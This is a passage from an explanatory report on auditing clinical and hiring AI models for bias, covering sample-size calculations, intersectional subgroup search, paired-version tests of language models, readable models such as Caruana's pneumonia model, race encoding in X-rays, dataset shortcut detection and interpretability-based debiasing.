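AEquity can also help a developer decide whether to collect more data from everyone or mainly from one group. Gulamali and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. They measured ranking accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Using AEquity to guide data collection narrowed the accuracy gap between Black and White patients by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the finding. Reporting only the gap can be misleading, because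 it can narrow even when accuracy falls for both groups. For consolidation, a dense area in the lung, the gap narrowed by 29%, but accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients.

The researchers could not check the X-ray labels because they had no better standard to compare them with, and many auditors will have the same problem.

### How many cases the test needs

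Only true cases count towards sensitivity, so a large test set can still be too small. Suppose an auditor wants to be able to tell a sensitivity of 90% in one group from 80% in another. She accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting this one if it does. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of true cases she needs in each group:

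n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.8 and p̄ is their average, 0.85. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The answer is 199 true cases per group.

If 5% of people have the condition, the auditor needs 3,980 people from each group to get 199 true cases. If the smaller group makes up 4% of patients and she doesn't select patients by group, she needs about 99,500 patients in total. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 90% versus 85%, takes 686 true cases per group, more than three times as many.

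An auditor with access to a large archive needs far fewer patients, 7,960 in total, if she deliberately selects patients from the small group. If she only wants to measure sensitivity, she could select only confirmed cases, 199 from each group. She could not then calculate precision or check calibration without adjusting for how she chose the patients. A small hospital may not have enough cases for any of these plans.

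Roy and colleagues turn the calculation around and ask what gap a given test could have found. Their formula for the smallest detectable gap, with the same power and level, is roughly

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of true cases in the smallest group and p is a typical error rate, which they set at 0.3. Group B in the earlier hospital example had 120 true cases, of which the model missed 30%. The formula gives about 17 percentage points, so a real gap of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

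Whether a gap between groups is statistically significant can depend more on the number of cases than on the size of the gap. In the simulation, the gap between racial groups averaged 27 percentage points but was significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases. The gap between people with and without secure access to food averaged 19 points and was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine true cases per test, whereas the smaller food-security group had 123.

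Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no gap is real, she has a 64% chance of reporting at least one false gap. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, that raises the requirement from 199 to about 380 true cases per group. Roy and colleagues use the milder Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the results from the strongest evidence to the weakest and applies a standard that is strictest for the first result and loosens down the list. This limits the expected share of false findings among the reported gaps to 5%, instead of trying to prevent any false finding.

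### Setting the pass rule and deciding

The auditor should set the pass rule before seeing the results. Otherwise she could pick the threshold that gives the verdict she wants, which would have been easy with the British police software.

A rule that passes any model without a "statistically significant" gap between groups rewards small tests, because they rarely find a significant gap. A better rule requires the developer to show that any gap is smaller than some limit, say ten percentage points. Suppose the measured sensitivity is 90% in both groups. The model would pass the first rule whatever the size of the test. Under the second rule, it passes with 199 true cases in each group, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 points. With 30 true cases in each, the interval runs from about −15 to +15, and the model fails until someone collects more data.

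If a model fails, the organisation can reject it, restrict it to the groups and uses for which it works, or repair it and test again. The new test should repeat every measure, because a repair that improves one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Roy and colleagues tried two common repairs in 48 simulated runs. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group improved calibration in 33 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed that gap in every run, from 51 to 22 percentage points on average. But staff would then have to know each patient's group to apply the model, which raises legal and ethical questions.

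### Searching for harmed combinations

A model can pass a bias test on each attribute separately and still be biased against people with a particular combination of attributes. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and a model that selects only the Black men and the White women. The model selects half of each sex and half of each race, so separate audits by race and by sex would show equal selection rates, even though it rejects every Black woman and every White man.

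Testing every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical, since 18 yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. Kearns and colleagues instead have the auditor train a second model, using only the protected attributes, to predict which healthy people the first model will wrongly flag. If the second model does better than guessing, its rule describes a group with an unusual false positive rate.

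They also weight each gap by the size of the group. For selection rates, the condition is

P(g) × |P(selected) − P(selected | g)| ≤ γ, for every group g in the search,

where P(g) is the group's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. A gap of 30 percentage points for 1% of people therefore counts the same as a gap of one point for 30% of people. This prevents chance results in tiny groups from dominating the search, but it also means that serious harm to a small minority can stay within the tolerance. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives a stricter version without the weight, which limits the largest gap between any group's members and everyone else.

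Kearns and colleagues proved that no fast method is likely to find the worst-treated group in every case. Ordinary learning methods often work in practice, and the researchers used simple regression to search a dataset of US communities with 18 protected attributes. But a harmed group may exist even if a search finds none.

A search for unfairly treated groups can also turn up meaningless ones, because any model that makes mistakes is "unfair" to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. An auditor therefore has to limit the search to groups with a reasonably simple description, and should then confirm any finding on new data.

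The problem also occurs outside invented examples. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2019 follow-up by the same researchers found that common methods for making models fair often equalised results for each attribute but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

Newer methods reduce the number of queries an auditor must make to a secret model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, describe a program called ALeBi, which chooses each query based on earlier answers. It learns only how the model's decisions compare between groups, without reconstructing the whole model, so the owner runs less risk of exposing its trade secret. The number of queries depends on how complicated those comparisons can be. A modified version still works if the owner falsifies some answers to hide bias, as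 long as the chance of falsification stays below one half.

But ALeBi estimates gaps in selection rates, which can be measured without outcome data. An auditor who wants to compare sensitivity still needs the 199 true cases, and collecting those is usually the expensive part.

### Comparing rankings across groups

Some models rank people instead of flagging them, and auditors often check these models by calculating ranking accuracy within each group. In medicine, this shows whether a model orders Black patients correctly relative to each other, but not whether it ranks them correctly against everyone else. The comparison with everyone else matters because a clinic usually has one queue and one threshold for treatment.

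*A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, August 2026) proposes counting every pair of patients in which at least one belongs to the group. The researchers tested the idea on PREVENT, an equation that predicts cardiovascular disease, using the records of 166,088 US patients. They measured how often the equation gave the higher risk to the person who fell ill sooner. It did so for 68.3% of pairs in which both patients had public insurance and 78.7% of pairs in which both had private insurance. When pairs from different groups were included, the figures were 63.0% and 81.6%, so the gap grew from 10.4 to 18.6 percentage points.

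A second analysis in the same paper complicates what looks like a hidden disadvantage for publicly insured patients. When Wang and colleagues considered only whether each person fell ill, not when, adding the mixed pairs raised the figure for public insurance from 67.6% to 82.5%. The results for Asian patients also reversed, from the best score of any named racial group in the analysis with timing (84.0%) to the worst in the one without it (71.0%).

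This may be partly because the new measure depends on how a group's overall risk compares with everyone else's. If a group has unusually high risk, the model can rank many of its sick members above healthy outsiders even if it is not good at telling the group's sick members from its healthy ones. The measure is a useful warning that within-group figures are incomplete, but auditors who use it should decide beforehand how to treat timing. Wang and colleagues also caution that the measure is very uncertain for small groups and does not assess calibration.

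### Paired-version tests for language models

A language model that answers open questions may have no score or agreed correct answer to compare across groups. A paired-version test avoids this problem by comparing the model's answers to two versions of the same case that differ only in the patient's group. The auditor needs no data on outcomes, and differences in illness between groups cannot explain the result because each case is compared only with itself.

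The largest medical example is *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic, according to TechTarget. Each case came in 32 versions with identical clinical details. Thirty-one versions described the patient's background, such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation, and a control version did not. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on matters such as urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

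Mount Sinai's own account, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, reports that the models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models directed patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. The patterns appeared in all nine models and survived correction for multiple comparisons.

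The design gives strong evidence that the descriptions themselves changed the recommendations, but how much harm those changes would do is less clear. A scan can be wasteful and an urgent referral can be helpful, so a difference alone does not show which version got the better advice. A doctor might also have good reason to treat a patient without a home differently, although *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* says that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences. No patient received care based on these answers, and AI companies have released many newer models since.

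Results from one model or task do not transfer reliably to another. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 evaluation of three Chinese language models, one model recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower. Another model was the most likely to leave ethnic minorities out of the teaching cases it invented. Repeating the tests in a new specialty takes little work. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used only 100 synthetic cases.

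The way an auditor presents the choices can distort a model's answers. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studies this problem in decision models, a class of AI product that appeared in September 2026. These models choose from a fixed list of options and assign a probability to each, rather than writing text. Software then acts on the choice without human review. Companies already use one such model, Jev, to score job candidates.

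The researchers collected 1,638,000 decisions from 12 models. Many of the questions could not be answered from the text. For example, one text described a rich and a poor part of a neighbourhood, and the question asked which group used drugs. The text didn't say, so the correct choice was "Can't answer". The researchers asked each question twice, swapping the first two options the second time. The swap changed between 0% and 72.6% of the choices, depending on the model and topic. Rerunning the tests with the questions in a different order changed only 0.52% of the choices, so chance cannot explain the effect of the swap.

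In a separate test, the models had to identify whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. One model answered yes almost every time, so it seemed to recognise nearly every stereotype when the stereotypical sentence came first and almost none when it came second. An auditor who used only one order could have reported either result, depending on which they chose.

Refusals can hide bias too. Jev chose "Can't answer" for 99.5% of the ambiguous questions and so had a bias score close to zero, but its probabilities were less neutral. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it assigned 64% to the refusal, 36% to the judge and nothing to the cook. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe an earlier audit that found no demographic effect in Jev across 150 paired scenarios, partly, according to the auditor, because answers went to the "don't know"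 option. Under the new protocol, auditors therefore swap the options, repeat the runs and check the probabilities as well as the choices.

Even a careful paired-version test can miss bias if the model infers the group from other details. The models in Roy and colleagues' simulation received none of the 15 attributes as inputs, so a test that changed a patient's insurance status would have found no difference. Yet the gap in error rates between insurance groups averaged 51 percentage points, because the clinical data contained misleading features linked to disadvantage.

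The same can happen with text. A doctor's note may never mention income but still give the patient's job, neighbourhood and history of missed appointments, and changing one word leaves those details in place. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) varies such details, using positive and negative versions of 32 characteristics that may stand in for a group. This catches more than a test of named groups, but only for the details the auditor thinks of. Where outcome data exist, comparing results by group remains the better check, because the results include the effect of everything the model can infer.

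### What an audit costs and how it can fail

A team at Stanford Health Care recorded what an audit required. The team tested two models that predict whether a patient is likely to die within about a year, so that staff can discuss the patient's wishes in time. Epic, a supplier of medical record software, developed one model, and Stanford developed the other. Waiting to see who died would have taken too long, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within a year (two years in primary care). It offered chocolates to encourage replies and used the answers as the label.

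The audit took about 115 hours, roughly three weeks for one full-time person, but it was spread over eight to ten months. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours, and asking doctors for labels and organising the incentives took another 48. The team estimated that a repeat would take 75 hours. All ten clinicians and programme leads the team surveyed said that results by group would affect their decision to use a model. Eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits, and five named lack of access to data.

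The audit found a gap that testing by sex alone would have missed. Among cancer inpatients whom doctors thought likely to die within a year, Epic's model flagged 27%. Of the 22 such patients who were Hispanic or Latino and whose recorded race was "Other", it flagged 2, and it flagged none of the 13 men in that group.

The evidence is still limited. The 95% confidence interval for 0 of 13 runs from 0% to about 25%, and its upper end is just below the overall figure. The team had also compared many groups, and had chosen its sample sizes to check overall calibration, not differences between groups. The doctors may have overestimated these patients' risk, although the team thought it more likely that the model had underestimated it. The result is a good reason to collect more cases before using the model for these patients.

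A result of "no gap" can be even harder to interpret. Roy and colleagues used simulated patients so that they would know which problems were real, then tried to make their own audit fail. The gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest gap the test could reliably detect between age groups was 33 points, so the audit had not shown that the models treated ages equally. They recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap and the number of true cases beside every result. Their formula for the smallest detectable gap is only a rough guide. For seven attributes, the average gap was below the calculated limit but still significant for all 16 diseases, probably because the significance test pooled three sets of patients and also counted differences in false positives.

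The audit did worse at explaining where a gap came from. One of its tools changes the features that may stand in for a group and measures how much the predictions move. When the researchers specified which features to change and planted only one problem at a time, the audit identified the cause in all 144 cases. They then had it change unrelated features in 48 runs where the model was at fault. It reported no material problem in 36 of those runs and attributed the gap to bad labels in the other 12, and nothing in the output showed that the wrong features had been changed.

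## The case for looking inside the model

An audit of results covers only the cases and groups that someone thought to include. It can also reveal a gap without revealing the cause, as Roy and colleagues' simulation showed. People who want to look inside the model argue that seeing what it relies on helps with both problems. An auditor who sees that a model lowers a risk score for a reason that makes no medical sense can act before any test case exposes the fault. In the best-known example, testing by group would probably have missed the fault.

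### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of arithmetic too complicated for anyone to follow. A less accurate program produced readable rules from the same data. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team was surprised to find a rule that a history of asthma lowered a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

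The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients at once, sometimes straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk of death.

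Testing the model on held-back patients would not have exposed this. Asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same intensive treatment, so a low predicted risk would have been accurate for them and could have been well calibrated. The prediction was wrong only about what would happen if the hospital sent them home, and the records contained little evidence of that.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see, so they chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature one visible weight.

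Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, covering 14,199 patients, with a more flexible kind of readable model called a generalized additive model. If p is a patient's predicted probability of dying, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten terms that each combine two features

Here x₁ to x₄₆ are the patient's recorded features, such as age, temperature and asthma, and β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. Each function f converts one feature into points, which the model adds up. The points from each function average zero across the training patients, so positive points raise the predicted risk and negative points lower it.

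For example, a baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a total of about −2.2. The age term adds −0.27 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 for those aged 86. If the other terms add up to zero, the predicted risk is 7.8% for the younger patient and 13.6% for the older one.

A reader can graph each term and check it separately. The asthma term was below zero for patients with asthma, which lowered their predicted risk, so the fault was visible in a single graph. Caruana and colleagues could fix it by deleting the term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raised the risk, without retraining the rest of the model.

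The additive model's readability did not reduce its accuracy. Its ranking accuracy was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees.

The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s rules had not. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also got faster and more aggressive care. An odd shape in the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently recorded every normal rate as zero.

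Caruana argues that deleting the asthma column before training would not solve the problem, because other features, such as wheezing, could carry the same pattern in a form that is harder to recognise. He recommends keeping sensitive attributes such as race and sex in the data, so that people can see their effects and edit them out. What needs editing depends on the model's purpose. For example, an insurer forecasting its costs would want the model to predict that asthmatic patients usually survive.

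Interpreting a readable model still takes knowledge of the subject. The age graph has small jumps at around 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first and that the second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, though it could also be noise. The graphs show associations rather than causes, and their shapes can change when someone adds or removes a feature and retrains the model.

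Size is another difficulty. The researchers built a second model of the same type to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its ranking accuracy of 0.783 nearly matched that of the best opaque method, but it had more than 4,000 terms. They suggest making the model manageable by sorting the terms by importance, overall or for one patient. Even then, reviewers might never open the graph that shows a fault affecting only a small group.

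### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should generally use readable models for decisions that can seriously affect someone's life. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Many developers address concerns about black boxes by adding a second, simpler model that explains the first. Rudin objects that this explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader may not know which cases those are.

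She also disputes that readable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, she finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Correcting problems in the data helped much more, and the team could find and fix those problems because they understood the models.

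Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff make a typing error in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. For comparison, she presents a rule list that a learning program produced from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for

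- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

Anyone reading these rules can see that they flag an 18-year-old man with no record but not an 18-year-old woman with the same history. A defence lawyer could object to that without running a test, but being able to see unequal treatment does not remove it. In a simulated audit, *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* found a gap between men and women of 0.256 on its fairness measure for a readable logistic regression. The gap for a random forest, which is more opaque, was 0.055 and could easily have been due to chance.

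Readability also does less to expose a bad label. The health model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted spending instead of illness. Every term in a readable version might have looked sensible, because older and sicker people tend to cost more. A reader would still have had to ask whether spending was the right thing to predict.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)* makes the rule stricter by requiring the organisation to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. Rudin also proposes a weaker rule that would require companies to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, since a company can report which readable models it tried but may struggle to prove that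 no equally accurate one exists.

She concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack people with the right training. Companies may also earn less from a model that anyone can copy. She thinks the extra effort is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences, but accepts that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

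The main reply to Rudin is that images and text are different. An additive model works for pneumonia because "asthma" and "age" each mean something on their own, but the brightness of one pixel doesn't, so a doctor would learn nothing from a graph for each pixel. Rudin accepts that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has brought major gains in computer vision, and that readability is harder to define there. She argues that developers can still build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy, for example by having a model compare new cases with earlier ones. But hospitals and employers already use many image and language models that are not readable, so auditors need ways to examine those too.

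### Explanations added afterwards

Saliency maps, a common tool for image models, highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output. In an example from Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for one photo of a dog. The maps show which part of the picture mattered but not how the network used it. A developer who published only the map for the correct answer could make a poor model look sensible.

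Explanations can also wrongly suggest bias. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them, even after allowing for age and criminal history. It concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because using age and criminal history in a more complicated way could produce the same pattern. ProPublica's model could match many of the scores and still misrepresent how COMPAS calculated them. Even if COMPAS doesn't use race, it could be unfair, because its errors could affect some racial groups more than others.

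The SHAP chart in the Boston admissions experiment carried the opposite risk, because it made a harmful input look minor. An organisation can also present an explanation that makes its model look cleaner than it is, as Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) warn in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*. An auditor should therefore treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input or the model and measuring the effect on the output.

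### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race as the label. The networks succeeded on chest X-rays, including images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. They also succeeded on chest CT scans (a ranking accuracy of 0.87 to 0.96, where guessing would give 0.5) and, less well, on mammograms (0.81).

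The researchers then tried to find out how the networks predicted race. They tested whether other information about the patients predicted it, and they removed parts of the images.

| Information available to the model | Ranking accuracy for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Disease labels only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
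| Chest X-ray without bone density information (Black patients) | 0.95–0.96 |
| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

None of the suspected causes explained how the networks could identify race from X-rays. In most cases, they performed nearly as well when given only one ninth of the image, and they still did better than guessing on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. Covering the areas that saliency maps highlighted reduced performance but didn't eliminate it. A developer therefore can't remove the information about race just by cropping out one part of the X-ray.

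The result doesn't extend equally to every kind of medical data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined heart ultrasound videos. Its models predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and their performance on race did not carry over well to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the models were inferring race from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so leaving race out of a model's inputs is weak protection against bias.

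Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, which leaves open whether a network trained only to find disease also encodes race. To check, an auditor can replace the disease network's last layer and train only the new layer to predict race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* did this for models of chest, eye and skin images and found substantial information about age, sex and race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 images and concluded that the model encoded such information beyond human levels.

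But a model can encode race without using it. Suppose h is the list of numbers the network computes just before its last layer, and the disease score is w · h, a weighted sum of those numbers. The auditor finds another set of weights, r, for which r · h predicts race. Moving h one step in the direction r changes the disease score by w · r, which can be zero. The auditor can then predict race from h, but moving h in this direction has no effect on the diagnosis. Even if w · r isn't zero, the race direction may overlap with real signs of disease.

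*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) states that it remains unclear how to establish whether a model uses the information it encodes about protected characteristics. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also separates whether a model encodes such information from whether it uses it.

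An auditor can change how strongly a model encodes an attribute and see whether the gap between groups changes with it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* applies this idea to chest X-rays and skin conditions. If the gap grows as the encoding gets stronger, the model is probably using the attribute as a shortcut. If it doesn't, the auditor should look for another cause. The method combines both views of auditing because it needs access to the model and results by group.

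### Finding shortcuts in the training data

Some shortcuts don't involve a patient's race or sex. The Jerusalem Post describes a skin cancer model that associated doctors' pen marks with malignant growths and produced 40% more false positives when marks were present. Researchers at Dartmouth Health studied models that appeared to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays but relied on clues such as the X-ray equipment or markers of the clinical site. When the researchers tried to remove these clues, the models relied on others.

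Checking the dataset before training may be easier than looking for shortcuts in a finished model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built a tool for this called G-AUDIT, which appeared in a journal in July 2026 (ICT&health, *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, 2026). It extends a method for medical images introduced in *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023). G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025).

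Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. If A is the attribute and Y the label, the basic formula is

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the earlier hospital example, where 30% of group A and 10% of group B had the condition, knowing a patient's group reduces the uncertainty from 0.722 to 0.675 bits. Utility is then 0.047, so a small number can represent a large difference in base rates. G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for chance and for the number of categories.

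Detectability measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the image or text. The tool trains a separate model to do this and tests it on cases left out of training. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. Even if camera type predicts cancer, a model can't use it as a shortcut when the image contains no trace of the camera. A visible ruler doesn't help the model predict cancer if rulers are equally common in photos of cancer and of benign moles.

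Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Body location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size were the greatest risks, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. The researchers had resized every image before the test, but the images still contained traces of their original dimensions. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed them. Skin colour had zero utility, meaning that it did not predict malignancy in this collection. A model could still be less accurate for some skin tones, because utility doesn't measure whether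 there are enough examples of each.

To estimate how much damage a shortcut could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the data and made it as informative as the real attributes. They then tested the model on images where the mark indicated the wrong answer, and ranking accuracy fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the mark was perfectly detectable and always misleading in the test.

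The tool also works on text and tables. In a set of doctors' notes labelled for stigmatising language, clinical specialty predicted the label better than race or sex did on two of three tasks. Relying on specialty could still harm particular groups, because about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, which may reflect how staff order tests as well as how ill the patient is.

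G-AUDIT examines what a dataset would let a model exploit, so it can't show what a particular model does. It also covers only recorded attributes, so it can't score the presence of a ruler if nobody noted which photos contained one. An expert must still judge each warning, because age or a symptom can have a high score for good medical reasons.

### Race and sex inside language models

A language model converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in these numbers, so moving the activations along a concept's direction makes the model treat the text as more about that concept. If race has such a direction, a developer can try to neutralise it.

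Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried this on models that screen job applicants. They first tested for bias with paired versions of a CV, changing the name to suggest a different race or sex. In simple tests, instructions not to discriminate worked well, and interview rates differed between groups by less than two percentage points in the four open models they examined.

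The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, and kept the instructions against bias. With details from Meta's careers pages, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps across all the tests reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

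To suppress the bias, Karvonen and Marks used artificial examples that differed in race or sex. For each layer of the model, they

1. averaged the activations for each of the two groups
2. subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, then rescaled it to length 1
3. found the point halfway between the two groups along that direction
4. moved the activations to that halfway point whenever the model processed new text.

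If v is an activation, u the direction and b the halfway point, the last step is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose one group averages 3 along the race direction and the other averages 1. The edit sets every applicant's value along that direction to 2 and leaves the parts of the activation at right angles to it unchanged.

This reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1 point. It also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned a link to a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The researchers had found the race direction using other text, so this result is good evidence that the direction represented more than a list of names.

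The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. A cruder edit, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The study covered only two races and two sexes, used no detailed job descriptions, and tested models that companies have since replaced. Outsiders can't apply the edit to a commercial model without access to its activations. The researchers discovered the bias by comparing outputs, then looked inside the models to find a way to repair it.

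*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) uses internal features both to look for bias and to remove it. Its sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into a small number of features from a list of about 16,000. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person can name.

Researchers ran hospital discharge notes through two small Gemma 2 models and looked for the internal features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature that responded to words such as "African American". It also responded to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Test cases written in advance might never have covered that association.

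Naming the features requires care. An existing catalogue linked one to vehicle repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to replacement heart valves.

To find out whether the race feature affected the output, Ahsan and Wallace turned it up and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points. This is strong evidence that the models connect Black patients with aggression. It doesn't measure how biased they are in normal use, because the researchers chose how far to turn the features up so as to produce an effect while keeping the text fluent.

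Suppressing the feature worked on a simple task. When asked to invent a patient with cocaine problems, the smaller model described a Black patient 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and suppressing the feature reduced it to 46%.

The results were much worse on more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models real patient notes, changed only the stated race, and asked whether the patient was at risk of a particular condition. Describing the patient as Black raised the odds of a "yes" by roughly 16% to 67%, depending on the condition. In another test, which used written cases of patients who all needed pain relief, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients. Switching off seven to nine race-related features had no effect on the gap in three of the five comparisons and reduced it only slightly in the other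 two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five, although it overcorrected in the cocaine test.

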